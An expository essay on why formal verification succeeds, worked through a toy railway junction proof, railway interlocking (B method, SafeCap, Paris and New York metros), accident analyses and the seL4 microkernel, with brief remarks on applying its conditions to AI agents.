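# Why formal assurance succeeds in some domains, and whether AI agents could meet its conditions

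## What a formal guarantee is and what it depends on

Formal assurance is confidence based on a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification. The specification states precisely, in logic or mathematics, what the system must or must not do. It may require only that a program never divide by zero, or it may define every output. A proof covers every input. Testing gives weaker evidence because an engineer runs the system only on chosen inputs, and however many runs succeed, the system may still fail on an untried input.

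Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1960s, and the method is now used outside the laboratory, though practitioners long doubted it would be. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than thirty formally verified, deployed systems, including compilers, cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels, an airport shuttle and software for a nuclear power station. They never call a program "bug-free", because every such success depends on a particular specification and particular assumptions.

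### The form of the guarantee

Every formal guarantee is a statement that a system satisfies its specification if the environment assumptions hold. An environment assumption is an unproven premise about the world outside the system, such as its hardware, users or sensors.

The software engineer Michael Jackson set out why the "if" matters so much. Customers want something to be true of the world, while a computer can only act where it touches the world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, therefore separates the requirement R (what the customer wants), the environment assertions E (what is true whatever the machine does) and the specification S (what the machine must do at its interface). The engineer's task is to establish

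E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows from E and S by logic, with no further knowledge of the world. Take a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller can only read sensors and switch a motor. Facts about the lift bridge the gap, for example that the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor switches off. If wear turns 8 inches into 12, a controller that meets its specification perfectly will stop the car in the wrong place.

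*What are Requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives an example from aviation. The requirement is that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, works only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The assumptions are that a sensor sends pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification enables reverse thrust exactly when there are pulses. The requirement follows logically from the specification and the assumptions, but if the wheels skid, the second assumption is false and the deduction no longer applies to the aircraft.

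Something close to this happened at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. A Lufthansa A320 landed in a thunderstorm, and for nine seconds after touchdown the pilots could not activate any of the braking mechanisms. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an earth bank, and two people died. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a causal study of the accident, traces the delay partly to a touchdown so light that it did not compress the left landing gear enough for the computer to deploy spoilers and reverse thrust. The wheel brakes would not work until the wheels reached a minimum speed. There were other causes too. The aircraft was 20 knots fast after a windshear warning, and water on the runway weakened the braking. The textbook *Software Engineering*, in its section *Safety requirements*, notes that the braking software met its specification, but the specification had left out this rare situation.

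### A junction with three variables

A railway junction small enough to check by hand shows what a proof consists of. (Real interlockings, the systems that keep signals and points consistent, are far larger.) Points are movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another, and a train may derail if it crosses them while they are not locked in place. Three yes/no variables describe the junction: L means the points are locked, G means the signal is green, and O means a train occupies the section. The safety property is "if G or O, then L".

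Three yes/no variables give eight states. When the points are locked, the property holds whatever the values of G and O, which gives four states. When the points are unlocked, it holds only if the signal is red and the section is empty, which adds one more. The property therefore holds in five of the eight states. In the other three, the points are unlocked while the signal is green, a train is present, or both.

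The junction starts unlocked, red and empty, and five steps can change it.

| Step | Possible when | Effect | Why "if G or O, then L" survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | always | L becomes true | L is true afterwards |
| Set green | L true, O false | G becomes true | L was true and does not change |
| Train enters | G true | O becomes true, G false | G was true, so L was true, and L does not change |
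| Train leaves | O true | O becomes false | O was true, so L was true, and L does not change |
| Unlock | G false, O false | L becomes false | G and O are both false, so the property demands nothing |

The property holds at the start and every possible step preserves it, so it holds after any number of steps. Five short arguments are therefore enough to prove it for every possible timetable at the junction. Logicians call such a property an inductive invariant.

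An inductive invariant may admit states that never occur. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) describes inductive invariants in general as over-approximating the reachable states. The invariant here permits five states, but only four can be reached from the starting state. The fifth (locked, green and occupied) cannot, because the signal turns green only when the section is empty and goes back to red as a train enters.

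"If O, then L" rules out a train on unlocked points and is true of this junction, but it cannot be proved from the table without adding G. Suppose the points are unlocked, the signal is green and the section is empty. "If O, then L" holds in that state, but stops holding when a train enters on the green signal. The junction never gets into that state, but the shorter property does not exclude it. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, uses the standard name for such a state, a counterexample to induction. Adding G to the property excludes it. In large systems, much of the work is finding such additions.

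The third row of the table assumes that the environment behaves in a certain way: trains enter only on green. A tired driver or a failed brake can make this assumption false. To model that, we add a step in which a train enters whatever the signal shows, and O becomes true. From the starting state, this step leads to unlocked, red and occupied, which is one of the three forbidden states. The step therefore does not preserve the invariant, and the proof fails. The original theorem is still true, but it covers only trains that stop at red. More logic cannot extend the guarantee to a train that doesn't stop. Someone has to change the railway, for instance by fitting a brake that stops any train passing a red signal before it reaches the points.

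### How engineers obtain the proof

A model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step, and either finds that no reachable state violates the property or returns a path to one that does. For the junction it would visit four states. But the number of states grows quickly. Ten independent junctions have over a billion combined states, and a single 64-bit integer has 2⁶⁴ values. Engineers therefore check simplified models, which might record only whether an integer is zero, for example. Huang and colleagues explain that, for suitable properties, if a search of the simplified model finds no violation, the original program has none either, but a violation found in the simplified model may not exist in the original. Tools can also use a symbol to represent all values of an input. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual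 Proof Engineering* describes a tool that automatically generated 16,748 such checks of library functions. Of these, 11,970 succeeded in ruling out certain kinds of memory error and other undefined behaviour.

In theorem proving, a person or a program writes an argument like the one in the last column of the table, and a small checking program, the kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, verifies each inference. The method can handle infinitely many states, because an invariant describes them without listing them. However, writing the proofs has taken a lot of labour. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, needed 237,000 lines of Lean to verify 16,700 lines of cryptographic code, some of it in production at Microsoft. AI agents now write most of those proofs. Early in the project, one component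 of an encryption algorithm took the team about six months. An additional algorithm now takes an agent about a week, plus a few days of human review. The tools improved over the same period, so the team does not estimate how much the agents contributed. Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it, so nobody needs to trust the agents.

Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves, which makes the analysis fast and automatic but less precise. To find out whether a division by x can fail, an analyser might record only whether each number is positive, negative, zero or unknown. The sum of two positive numbers is positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number is unknown, because it could be positive, negative or zero. If x is positive, the division is safe for every input the program could receive. If x is unknown, the analyser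 has to raise an alarm, which may be false.

Large projects usually describe a system at several levels of detail and connect the levels by refinement, a proof that the simpler description allows every behaviour of the more detailed one. In the junction, "lock" is one step. A more detailed design might split it into a command to a motor, a movement of the rails and a report from a detector, with L becoming true only when the detector reports. The engineer shows that each detailed step either matches a step in the table or leaves L, G and O unchanged. The invariant then also holds for the detailed design and doesn't have to be proved again.

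### What nobody has proved

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved, including the environment assumptions. For the cryptographic code, Ho and colleagues also list the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, Lean's kernel and their own descriptions of certain processor instructions. For the verified operating-system kernel seL4, *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the machine, and the hardware. These unproved parts can contain faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the Lean runtime underneath a verified compression library. Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving more of it, but seL4's developers concede that there will always be "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world".

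The specification is also part of the trusted base. *SoK* (2026), a review of verification for zero-knowledge proof systems, notes that a misstated theorem passes the proof checker while establishing nothing. In the junction example, if the condition "O false" is deleted from the step that sets the signal green, every argument in the table still goes through and the invariant still holds, but the signal can now let a second train into an occupied section. The invariant, "If G or O, then L", is about derailment, and the specification doesn't mention collisions.

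*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in OSS-Verify, a much larger project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. OSS-Verify applied an AI agent to 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications by hand, it reused existing test programs and had the agent prove that each one never crashes. Lim and colleagues built a small library whose test program opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it. The proof succeeds for every input up to 64 megabytes. But a user who reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream makes the library read 16 bytes past the end, because the code checks each request against the stream's total length instead of the bytes remaining. They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to deciding what to prove.

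Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that the system satisfies the specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification captures what people need. Proof can settle verification but can only help with validation, because the needs that the specification is compared with are in people's heads. To validate their formal specification, Ho and colleagues keep it aligned with the published standard, ideally line by line, run it on official test cases, and prove properties that any correct version should have, such as that decryption reverses encryption. This approach depends on having a good standard to start from.

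### AI agents and the seven conditions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as tool calls, over many steps with little human direction. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines an agent as a system that senses its surroundings, acts on them partly on its own initiative, and uses tools when a goal requires them.

Seven features might explain why formal assurance works in some domains and disappoints in others. We can ask whether a railway, a kernel or an agent has each one, but their role in success is still a hypothesis. The successes may share a feature because it caused them, or only because people thought projects with that feature were worth attempting. A lasting success without one of the features would be evidence against that feature, and a failure with all seven would show that the list is incomplete.

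1. *Closed world.* Does the model list, or at least bound, everything that can affect the property? The junction had a closed world until a train passed a red signal.

2. *Stable specification.* Do people agree on what counts as correct, can they write it down, and do they change it slowly? Encryption has published standards. Airline scheduling is harder than it looks: Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight, and whether two planes can fly the same one.

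3. *Tractable state.* Can engineers search the possible states, or cover them with invariants, at bearable cost?

4. *Defined semantics.* Does the component under proof have an exact mathematical meaning that a proof can use? A processor instruction does, for practical purposes. Jackson's contrast is between hitting a key on a keyboard, which the circuitry makes unambiguous, and one car hitting another, which people can dispute.

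5. *Complete mediation.* Does every effect that matters pass through a checked interface? If so, a proof about the interface may be enough, even when nobody understands what lies behind it. *Containment Verification* (2026) takes this route with software that surrounds an AI agent. Its trusted base excludes the AI model, the prompts and the training, but includes the assumption that every external effect passes through the interface the proof describes.

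6. *Safe fallback state.* Is there a state, such as a stopped train, that is acceptable whenever something is in doubt? Withholding reverse thrust is right in the air and wrong on a wet runway, so the A320's computer had no single answer that was safe in both.

7. *Recoverable cost.* Do reuse, regulation or high stakes repay the work of specifying and proving? The seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, by Lim and colleagues' account, and in Huang and colleagues' survey the effort runs from a quarter of a person-year for a web application to 250 for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. AI agents are cutting the cost of the proofs quickly. They have done less for the cost of deciding what to prove, which still takes expert review.

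## Railway interlocking and driverless metros

Railway signalling is the usual example of successful formal assurance, and one of the most studied. *Formal Methods in Railways* (Ferrari and ter Beek, 2021) found 328 studies, 40% of them on interlockings. Only 1.5% were full case studies, and most relied on worked examples or experience reports, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

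### Two safety systems

An interlocking controls the points and signals at a station or junction. When a signaller asks for a route, the interlocking checks that no conflicting route is in use, locks the points along the way and only then shows a proceed signal. Once the train has passed, it releases the track for other trains. The first interlockings, in 1843, were mechanical. Relays followed in 1929 and computers in 1978, according to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026).

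A computer-based interlocking repeatedly reads its inputs (which sections of track are occupied, how the points lie, what the signals show), computes a response, and sends commands to the equipment. In Solid State Interlocking, the most common computer-based type on British main lines, the core program is the same everywhere, and engineers write additional rules for each site. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) explains that one safety argument about reading inputs and sending commands covers every site that uses the same hardware, but the computing stage differs from site to site and needs a separate check at each one.

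Automatic train protection calculates how fast a train can go and still stop in time, and applies the emergency brake if the train goes faster. On metros with communications-based train control (CBTC), trains report their positions by radio, and a trackside computer called a zone controller sends each train the point on the track that it must not pass.

### Line 14, Roissy and Canarsie

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 without drivers. Engineers developed its train protection software with the B method, which the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced as a way of writing a program and its proof together.

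In B, an engineer starts with an abstract machine, made up of variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. A tool called Atelier B then generates proof obligations, small theorems that together show the design is correct. A typical one is that an operation preserves the invariant, like a row of the junction table. The engineer adds detail in steps, proving that each version refines the one before, until a program can translate the result into Ada, an ordinary programming language. The top-level specification describes how the outputs must relate to the inputs but gives no algorithm, because otherwise the proof would show little more than that the code matches a copy of itself.

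The software for Line 14 took more than 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations. Atelier B proved over 90% of them automatically, and people proved about 8%, or some 2,250. Engineers ran no unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code) on the proved software, but they still tested the assembled system. The driverless shuttle at Roissy airport needed a larger model, with 183,000 lines and 43,610 obligations, but people had to prove only 3.3% of those, or about 1,440, which is fewer than for Line 14.

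Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that no bug had been found in Line 14's proved software since the team completed the proofs, either in later tests or in service. They work for CLEARSY, the company that makes Atelier B, so an independent review would carry more weight. They also acknowledge that the trusted base includes Atelier B, which was not itself formally developed. In one typical train protection project, engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover and had to prove 15% of them by hand. That project also contained 110,000 lines of handwritten code outside the proof, which the engineers had classed as not critical to safety.

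Siemens built on the Line 14 work for New York's Canarsie line, where conditions were less orderly because trains with CBTC share the track with trains that lack it. The designers had to allow for trains that send no position reports and receive no limits. Siemens still developed all the safety-critical software in B, including the fallback modes. Its team had expected the formal work to be a burden, but concluded that the total cost, from specification to certification, was lower than with conventional development. Ter Beek and colleagues report this conclusion but give no figures.

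### SafeCap and the main line

Main-line layouts are more complicated than those of most metros. Early model checkers could search the states of only small networks. Later ones handled larger networks, partly by leaving out equipment that cannot affect the property being checked. SafeCap, a tool that grew out of research projects led by Newcastle University, avoids this search. It works in four steps.

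1. An engineer turns the scheme plan, the diagram of tracks, points and signals, into a mathematical model. The later steps are automatic.
2. SafeCap runs the site's rules on symbols instead of particular values, and so breaks them into separate state updates, each with a condition and an effect. There are typically around 10,000.
3. It pairs every update with every safety invariant, of which there are about 50. Each pair gives a conjecture, that the update preserves the invariant.
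4. A prover tries each conjecture. For each failure, SafeCap produces a report showing the relevant lines of the site's rules and the relevant part of the plan.

One of the invariants requires the program to confirm that every track section over a set of points is clear before commanding the points to a new position. An update that moves the points after checking only one of two sections would fail to preserve this invariant.

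With 50 invariants and 10,000 updates, SafeCap has 500,000 conjectures to check. The interlocking may have about 2^2,000 states, a number with more than 600 digits, but SafeCap doesn't examine them one by one because its invariants, like the junction's, are inductive. The number of conjectures also grows only in proportion to the size of the system. The largest of three interlockings for which Iliasov and colleagues give timings had 112,560 updates and 55 invariants, or about six million conjectures. SafeCap took 265 seconds to check them on a 16-core computer.

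By 2022 engineers had used SafeCap on 26 British interlockings, six as trials and twenty in live commercial projects. In the trials it consistently found the errors the team already knew about, including some planted on purpose, in minutes rather than the weeks manual checking would take. *SafeCap*, a page by SYSTRA, an engineering firm involved in the work, reports that the tool also found errors the people running the trials had not known about. Some would have let points move under a train, though none of the data was in service.

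Iliasov and colleagues sort SafeCap's findings into four kinds:

- *Errors* need correcting.
- *Vulnerabilities* cannot lead to a violation at present, because some other rule prevents the dangerous combination, but a change to seemingly unrelated data could remove that protection.
- *Intentional violations* are exceptions that the railway wants, for example to let one train couple to another.
- *False positives* are reports where no violation exists.

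A vulnerability is a counterexample to induction, as in the junction example. Strengthening the invariant would remove it, but signalling engineers want to see it because it shows that safety depends on an interaction that the next person to edit the data may not notice. Iliasov and colleagues do not say how many findings fell into each group, so their paper does not show how often SafeCap catches errors that manual checks would have missed.

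In 2022 SafeCap was advisory, and engineers used it in addition to manual checks and tests. Before it could replace any of those, its developers would need a safety case, a structured argument that the tool will not let a serious error through, which they were preparing. *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the changes that commercial use forced on a tool already approved for the British railway. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) formalises SafeCap's inference rules in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), which bears directly on whether its proofs deserve trust. *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a substantial number of live projects but stresses that SafeCap covers only part of the checking that a site's data needs. None of the three abstracts mentions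 replacing manual checks, so SafeCap probably still works alongside them.

### Proving "no collisions"

None of SafeCap's invariants states that trains never collide. Iliasov and colleagues call it "almost hopeless" to verify the absence of collisions and derailments in the strictest sense. A signal can give a driver very little information, and only over a short distance. Trains differ in how well they brake, and drivers sometimes misjudge and pass a red signal. Some operations even require contact that such a theorem would rule out, as when a driver couples two trains by running one up against the other.

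SafeCap therefore checks derived signalling principles, which are rules that experts worked out from the basic aims and wrote into standards. One such rule requires an overlap, a stretch of track beyond a red signal in which a train can stop safely if its driver brakes late. The proof can show that the interlocking keeps the overlap clear. Whether the overlap is long enough depends on brakes and drivers, and the evidence for that comes from expert review, risk assessment and two centuries of operation. In Jackson's terms, SafeCap helps show that the machine meets the specification S, but the argument that meeting S satisfies the requirement R rests largely on experience.

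CLEARSY proved that trains on New York's Line 7, the Flushing line, cannot collide, run too fast or derail on an unlocked switch, provided a list of assumptions holds. These assumptions can be stronger where a communications-based train control (CBTC) system brakes trains automatically than on a main line where a driver has to notice a signal. *System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) describes the method as representing each part of the system, from computers to the mechanics of train and rail, by properties that are assumed to hold. According to a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Scalability of Formal Methods*, the project's main result was a document called the "Book of assumptions".

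CLEARSY used Event-B, which extends B from software to whole systems, including equipment and operating procedures. The need for it became clear with Alstom's Urbalis 400, a CBTC product that runs on more than 100 lines. Alstom had used B to prove that the zone controller's software met its specification, but the proof didn't show that the specified algorithm kept trains safe. The Event-B models added what the proof lacked, by relating trains' actual positions to the positions the software calculates.

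### A hidden assumption in Paris

RATP, which runs the Paris Métro, has been adding a communications-based train control (CBTC) system called Octys to older lines while keeping their existing interlockings. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) describes an attempt to prove that the combination is safe. One of its examples shows how a proof reveals an unstated assumption.

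The interlocking detects trains with track circuits, electrical detectors that each cover one section of track. A failed track circuit reports its section as occupied, which is safe but delays trains. Octys reduces these delays by using the zone controller's own record of train positions as a backup. If either source reports a section free, the interlocking treats it as free.

The backup also delays detection of a real train. A track circuit alone takes about 0.2 seconds to register a train, and the route through the zone controller takes longer. If the delay were long enough, a short, fast train could leave a section before the interlocking registered its arrival. The interlocking would then lose track of the train and might release the points ahead of it.

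Take a train moving from section N₀ into the next section, N₁. The interlocking must register N₁ as occupied no later than it registers N₀ as free. Suppose that it registers an arrival at most T_max after the front of the train enters a section, and registers a section as free at least T_min after the rear leaves. The order is then right whenever

(time the front enters N₁) + T_max ≤ (time the rear leaves N₀) + T_min.

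The two sections adjoin, so the front enters N₁ at the same spot where the rear later leaves N₀. Between those two moments the train travels exactly its own length, which takes least time for the shortest train at the highest speed. The requirement is therefore

T_max − T_min ≤ minimum train length / maximum speed.

For example, a 75-metre train travelling at 20 metres per second covers its own length in 3.75 seconds, so T_max could exceed T_min by at most 3.75 seconds.

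The real Octys parameters satisfy this inequality, but the design documents contained neither the inequality nor the argument for it. An operator who later ordered shorter trains or raised the speed limit could therefore have violated it unknowingly.

Déharbe and colleagues found that their informal arguments were far from complete until they had written and proved the Event-B models. They also removed assumptions from the models and confirmed that the proof then failed, which showed that it depended on them. The proof also assumes that the old interlocking was safe before CBTC was added. No theorem could establish that the models were complete, so the team had to go through all the source documents to rule out any function that bypassed the mechanisms they had modelled. The work was unfinished in 2017, but RATP was by then considering system-level proof as its next step (Bonvoisin, 2017,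 *25 years of formal methods at RATP*).

Computers can check some assumptions directly. Proved software still relies on data about each line, such as gradients, speed limits and signal positions. People used to spend more than six months checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, and Lecomte and colleagues report that tools now do it in minutes once engineers have formalised the rules. When Siemens first tried such a tool on data with three deliberate errors, it found all three and a fourth that manual review had missed.

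### The Washington collision

No such tool can check in advance that a sensor will keep giving correct readings. On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Washington's train control was not formally verified, so the accident does not count against any proof, but it does show how a false input can cause sound logic to produce an unsafe result.

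The Washington Metro's train control system used track circuits to locate trains and sent speed commands to keep them apart. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the failure to electronic modules in one circuit, where an unwanted oscillation produced a signal that looked like that of an empty track. When train 214 entered that section, the system stopped detecting it. The train no longer received speed commands, so it halted. Train 112, behind it, received a command of 0 mph for 39 seconds. The command then returned to 55 mph because the track ahead appeared clear. The collision cut power to the track 48 seconds later. Investigators found the operator of train 112 dead in the cab, with the emergency brake button pressed in.

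The 55 mph command would have been correct if the track had been empty. The Octys proof assumes that the interlocking will register a train within T_max of its arrival. In Washington the equivalent assumption was false, so a valid proof that relied on it would not have protected the passengers. The Paris designers count on a failed track circuit to report "occupied", but the failed Washington circuit reported the track as clear.

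Maintenance could have kept the assumption true. After two near-collisions in 2005, the transit authority had developed a better test for track circuits. The NTSB concluded that this test would have exposed the faulty circuit, but none of the technicians its investigators interviewed knew about the test.

### The seven conditions on the railway

Railways come close to a *closed world* because rails confine trains to known paths, whereas a car may meet almost anything on a road. Canarsie shows that some trains need not cooperate, as long as the model bounds what they can do. But people have to keep the real railway consistent with the model. SafeCap's results, for instance, apply only if installers have wired the equipment as the plans show.

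The *specification* is old and written down, but signalling principles differ between railways and change over time. SafeCap's developers now label separate sets of properties for different uses. *Tractable state* came mainly from induction, though it also helps that a large British station is typically divided into two to four interlockings, each with its own program. *Defined semantics* is the easiest condition to meet here, because the proofs are about programs written in B or in a signalling language with an exact translation into logic.

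Whether *complete mediation* holds depends on the line. Points move only when the interlocking commands them, but a driver can pass a red signal. Automatic train protection closes most of that gap by taking control of the brakes.

The stopped train is the best-known *safe fallback state* in engineering, and much of railway design relies on it. But stopping protects a train only if the trains behind it also stop, as they did not when train 112 hit the stationary train 214. Stopping also disrupts service, so designers sometimes decide against it. In Octys, a signal turns red when a train passes it or when a signaller cancels the route in an emergency. For a few seconds, the zone controller may be unable to distinguish the two. Braking every time would stop trains unnecessarily, so the controller waits. Déharbe and colleagues had to prove how long it can wait and still stop the train before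 the cancelled route becomes dangerous.

Regulation doesn't seem to explain the *recoverable cost*, because EN 50128, the European standard for railway safety software, first came into force in 2001, three years after Line 14 opened. Ter Beek and colleagues say in one place that the standard makes formal methods mandatory for software at the highest safety level, and in another that it strongly recommends them. The second description fits better with Iliasov and colleagues' remark in 2022 that industrial use was still scarce. EN 50716, which appeared in 2023 and is replacing EN 50128, keeps the recommendation and extends the rules to software on trains.

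In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make the work ten times faster. For Line 14, the customer, RATP, required them. Alstom and Siemens have since spread the cost of their B models by reusing them from one metro to the next. In its system-level proofs for New York, CLEARSY halved the effort on a second project by reusing models from the first. CLEARSY also tried B on microchips with the manufacturer STMicroelectronics. The resulting circuits passed their tests, but one model had gone through 190 iterations, the work had tied up CLEARSY's best engineers, and the method found no market.

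## The seL4 operating-system kernel

The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, assumes almost nothing about the programs running on it, which may be faulty or hostile, whereas a railway proof needs assumptions about how trains and drivers behave.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor. Nothing protects the rest of the machine from a fault there, so one kernel bug can crash the computer or let an attacker take control of it. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of faults. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. On 29 July 2009, its developers, the Trustworthy Systems group in Australia, completed the proof that its C code meets its specification. According to the seL4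 Foundation's *seL4 News*, no earlier kernel had a machine-checked proof that extended to its code.

### Microkernels and capabilities

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the functions that need full control of the processor. It runs threads, keeps programs' memory apart, lets programs call one another, shares out processor time and handles interrupts. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, so a fault in one of them need not spread to the others.

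Programs on seL4 access objects through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies an object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program, and specifies what its holder may do with that object. A program without a capability for an object cannot use it. A holder can pass on a copy with the same or fewer rights, and can revoke that copy later. For example, a drone's camera program might hold capabilities for the camera and for a channel to the radio, but none for the motors. An attacker who took over the camera program could send false pictures but could not command the motors.

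Capabilities also prevent the confused deputy attack. On most systems, an access list records which users and programs may open each file. Someone without permission to write to a file can sometimes trick a privileged service into writing there, because the system checks the service's rights, not the requester's. Under seL4, the requester would have to supply a capability for the file, which they don't have.

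### From security properties to machine code

The chain of proof consists of four descriptions of the kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein et al., 2010) sets out the first three. These three differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the thread to run next.

1. The *abstract specification* defines what each operation does but not how. It lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.
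2. The *executable specification* fixes a method. The scheduler searches queues for the ready thread with the highest priority, and threads of equal priority take turns.
3. The *C code* does the same with pointers and tightly packed data, for speed.
4. The *binary* is the machine code that a compiler produces from the C.

The team wrote the first version of the kernel in Haskell, a language that is easy to translate into logic. They imported this version into the proof assistant Isabelle as the executable specification, and programmers then rewrote it in C by hand. Nobody has to trust the rewriting, because the team proved that the C code itself conforms to the specification.

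Refinement proofs connect the levels. The team first defined which detailed states correspond to which simpler ones. For example, a linked list of threads in the C code might correspond to a plain set of threads in the specification. The team then matched each detailed step to a simpler one. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code can do nothing that the abstract specification forbids. Finding and proving invariants took 80% of the effort in the proof linking the two specifications.

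In the last step, an automatic tool checks that the binary has the same meaning as the C code in the proof. This means users don't have to trust the compiler on the processor types the tool supports.

A kernel could meet its specification and still leak secrets if the specification allowed it. Researchers therefore proved three security properties of the abstract specification, and the refinement proofs extend them to the code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), integrity means that a program cannot modify data without authorisation, confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without authorisation, and availability means that it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources. The proofs differ between processor types. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality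 proof only in August 2026.

### Programs that may do anything

Klein and colleagues model a running program as a step that can change any memory the program can access, in any way. The proof therefore covers every possible program, including malicious ones. If a program calls the kernel with meaningless arguments, the kernel returns an error message.

In the junction example, the proof failed as soon as we added a step in which a train enters on red. The seL4 model includes the equivalent step from the start, and the proof still works because the processor's memory hardware acts like an automatic brake on a railway. The kernel controls this hardware, which keeps each program out of the kernel's memory and other programs' memory, so a program has to call the kernel to affect anything else.

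The engineers listed every call that a program can make to the kernel and proved that the kernel handles each one correctly, without having to describe the programs themselves. The guarantee therefore holds however large a program is and whether or not anyone understands it, which is why researchers have tried the same approach with AI agents.

The guarantee covers which objects a program can reach, but not what the program does with them. A drone's flight controller, for example, needs a capability for the motors, and it can use that capability to crash the drone. People also decide which capabilities each program receives, and seL4 enforces those decisions even when they are mistaken.

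DARPA, the US military's research agency, has paid for trials of this kind of separation on aircraft. In February 2017 Boeing flew an uncrewed Little Bird helicopter with seL4 on its mission computer. Hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the computer in mid-air and compromised some subsystems, but did not disturb the flight. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody managed to compromise the seL4-based system.

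Such trials are much weaker evidence than the proof, because they show only that certain attackers failed with the time and access they had. They also test a whole design, including how engineers divided the software into separate programs, so they cannot show how much of the protection came from seL4. But they do test the hardware and the configuration, which the proof assumes are correct.

A more recent DARPA project tests whether existing software can benefit from seL4 without a rewrite. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) describe how Collins Aerospace ran its unmodified drone mission software in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a mission with several drones in a simulation connected to real hardware, not in actual flight.

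### Size and effort

The figures usually given for seL4 measure different things. The 2009 figures below come from Klein and colleagues and from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and the last row comes from Heiser.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8,700 lines | All the C code in the 2009 kernel (there were also 600 lines of assembly code) |
| 7,500 lines | The C code that the proof covers, which leaves out 1,200 lines that start the machine |
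| 200,000 lines | The Isabelle proof in 2009, including libraries and generated proofs |
| 11 person-years | The correctness proof for seL4 itself |
| 20 person-years | The same proof plus about 9 person-years on reusable tools and libraries |
| 25 person-years | The whole project, including design, documentation and programming |
| Over 1 million lines | All the seL4 proofs in 2026 |

The first proof was about 27 times as long as the code it covered. Klein and colleagues estimated that with their tools and experience, a similar kernel and its proof would take 8 person-years, twice the effort of building an ordinary kernel with no assurance. Trustworthy Systems estimates that conventional security certification, at a rule-of-thumb price of $1,000 per line, would have cost $8.7 million and given less assurance. These estimates come from seL4's own developers, and nobody has repeated the project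 to test them.

The team found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of them before the C proof began. Many of the rest could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole, though their causes were often as simple as a typing error. The earlier proof, between the two specifications, had led to about 500 changes in them, about half of which concerned mistakes in the design or the algorithms.

### Why the kernel had to be small

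Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. This is partly because every operation has to preserve every invariant, including those about parts of the kernel it is not supposed to touch. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants has 100 combinations to prove, and one with 20 of each has 400. SafeCap avoids this growth because much the same invariants apply to small and large stations, but a new kernel feature tends to bring new invariants.

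If proof effort grows with the square of specification length, a kernel with a specification twice as long as seL4's would take 44 person-years to prove, four times seL4's 11. If designers could split that kernel into two independent halves, each would take 11 person-years, for a total of 22. In practice, the interface between the halves would need extra specification, and a minimal kernel's functions depend on each other too closely to separate cleanly. A conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as long, the proof would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years.

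seL4's designers therefore kept out of the kernel everything that could run elsewhere, and simplified what was left.

Most kernels take memory as they need it from a pool called a heap, but seL4 has no heap. When it starts, it gives all the free memory to the first program, which shares it out. To create a thread, a program must supply the memory for the kernel's record of that thread from its own share. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and a hostile program cannot use up memory that belongs to others. The proof has to show only that this mechanism works, not that programs share out memory sensibly.

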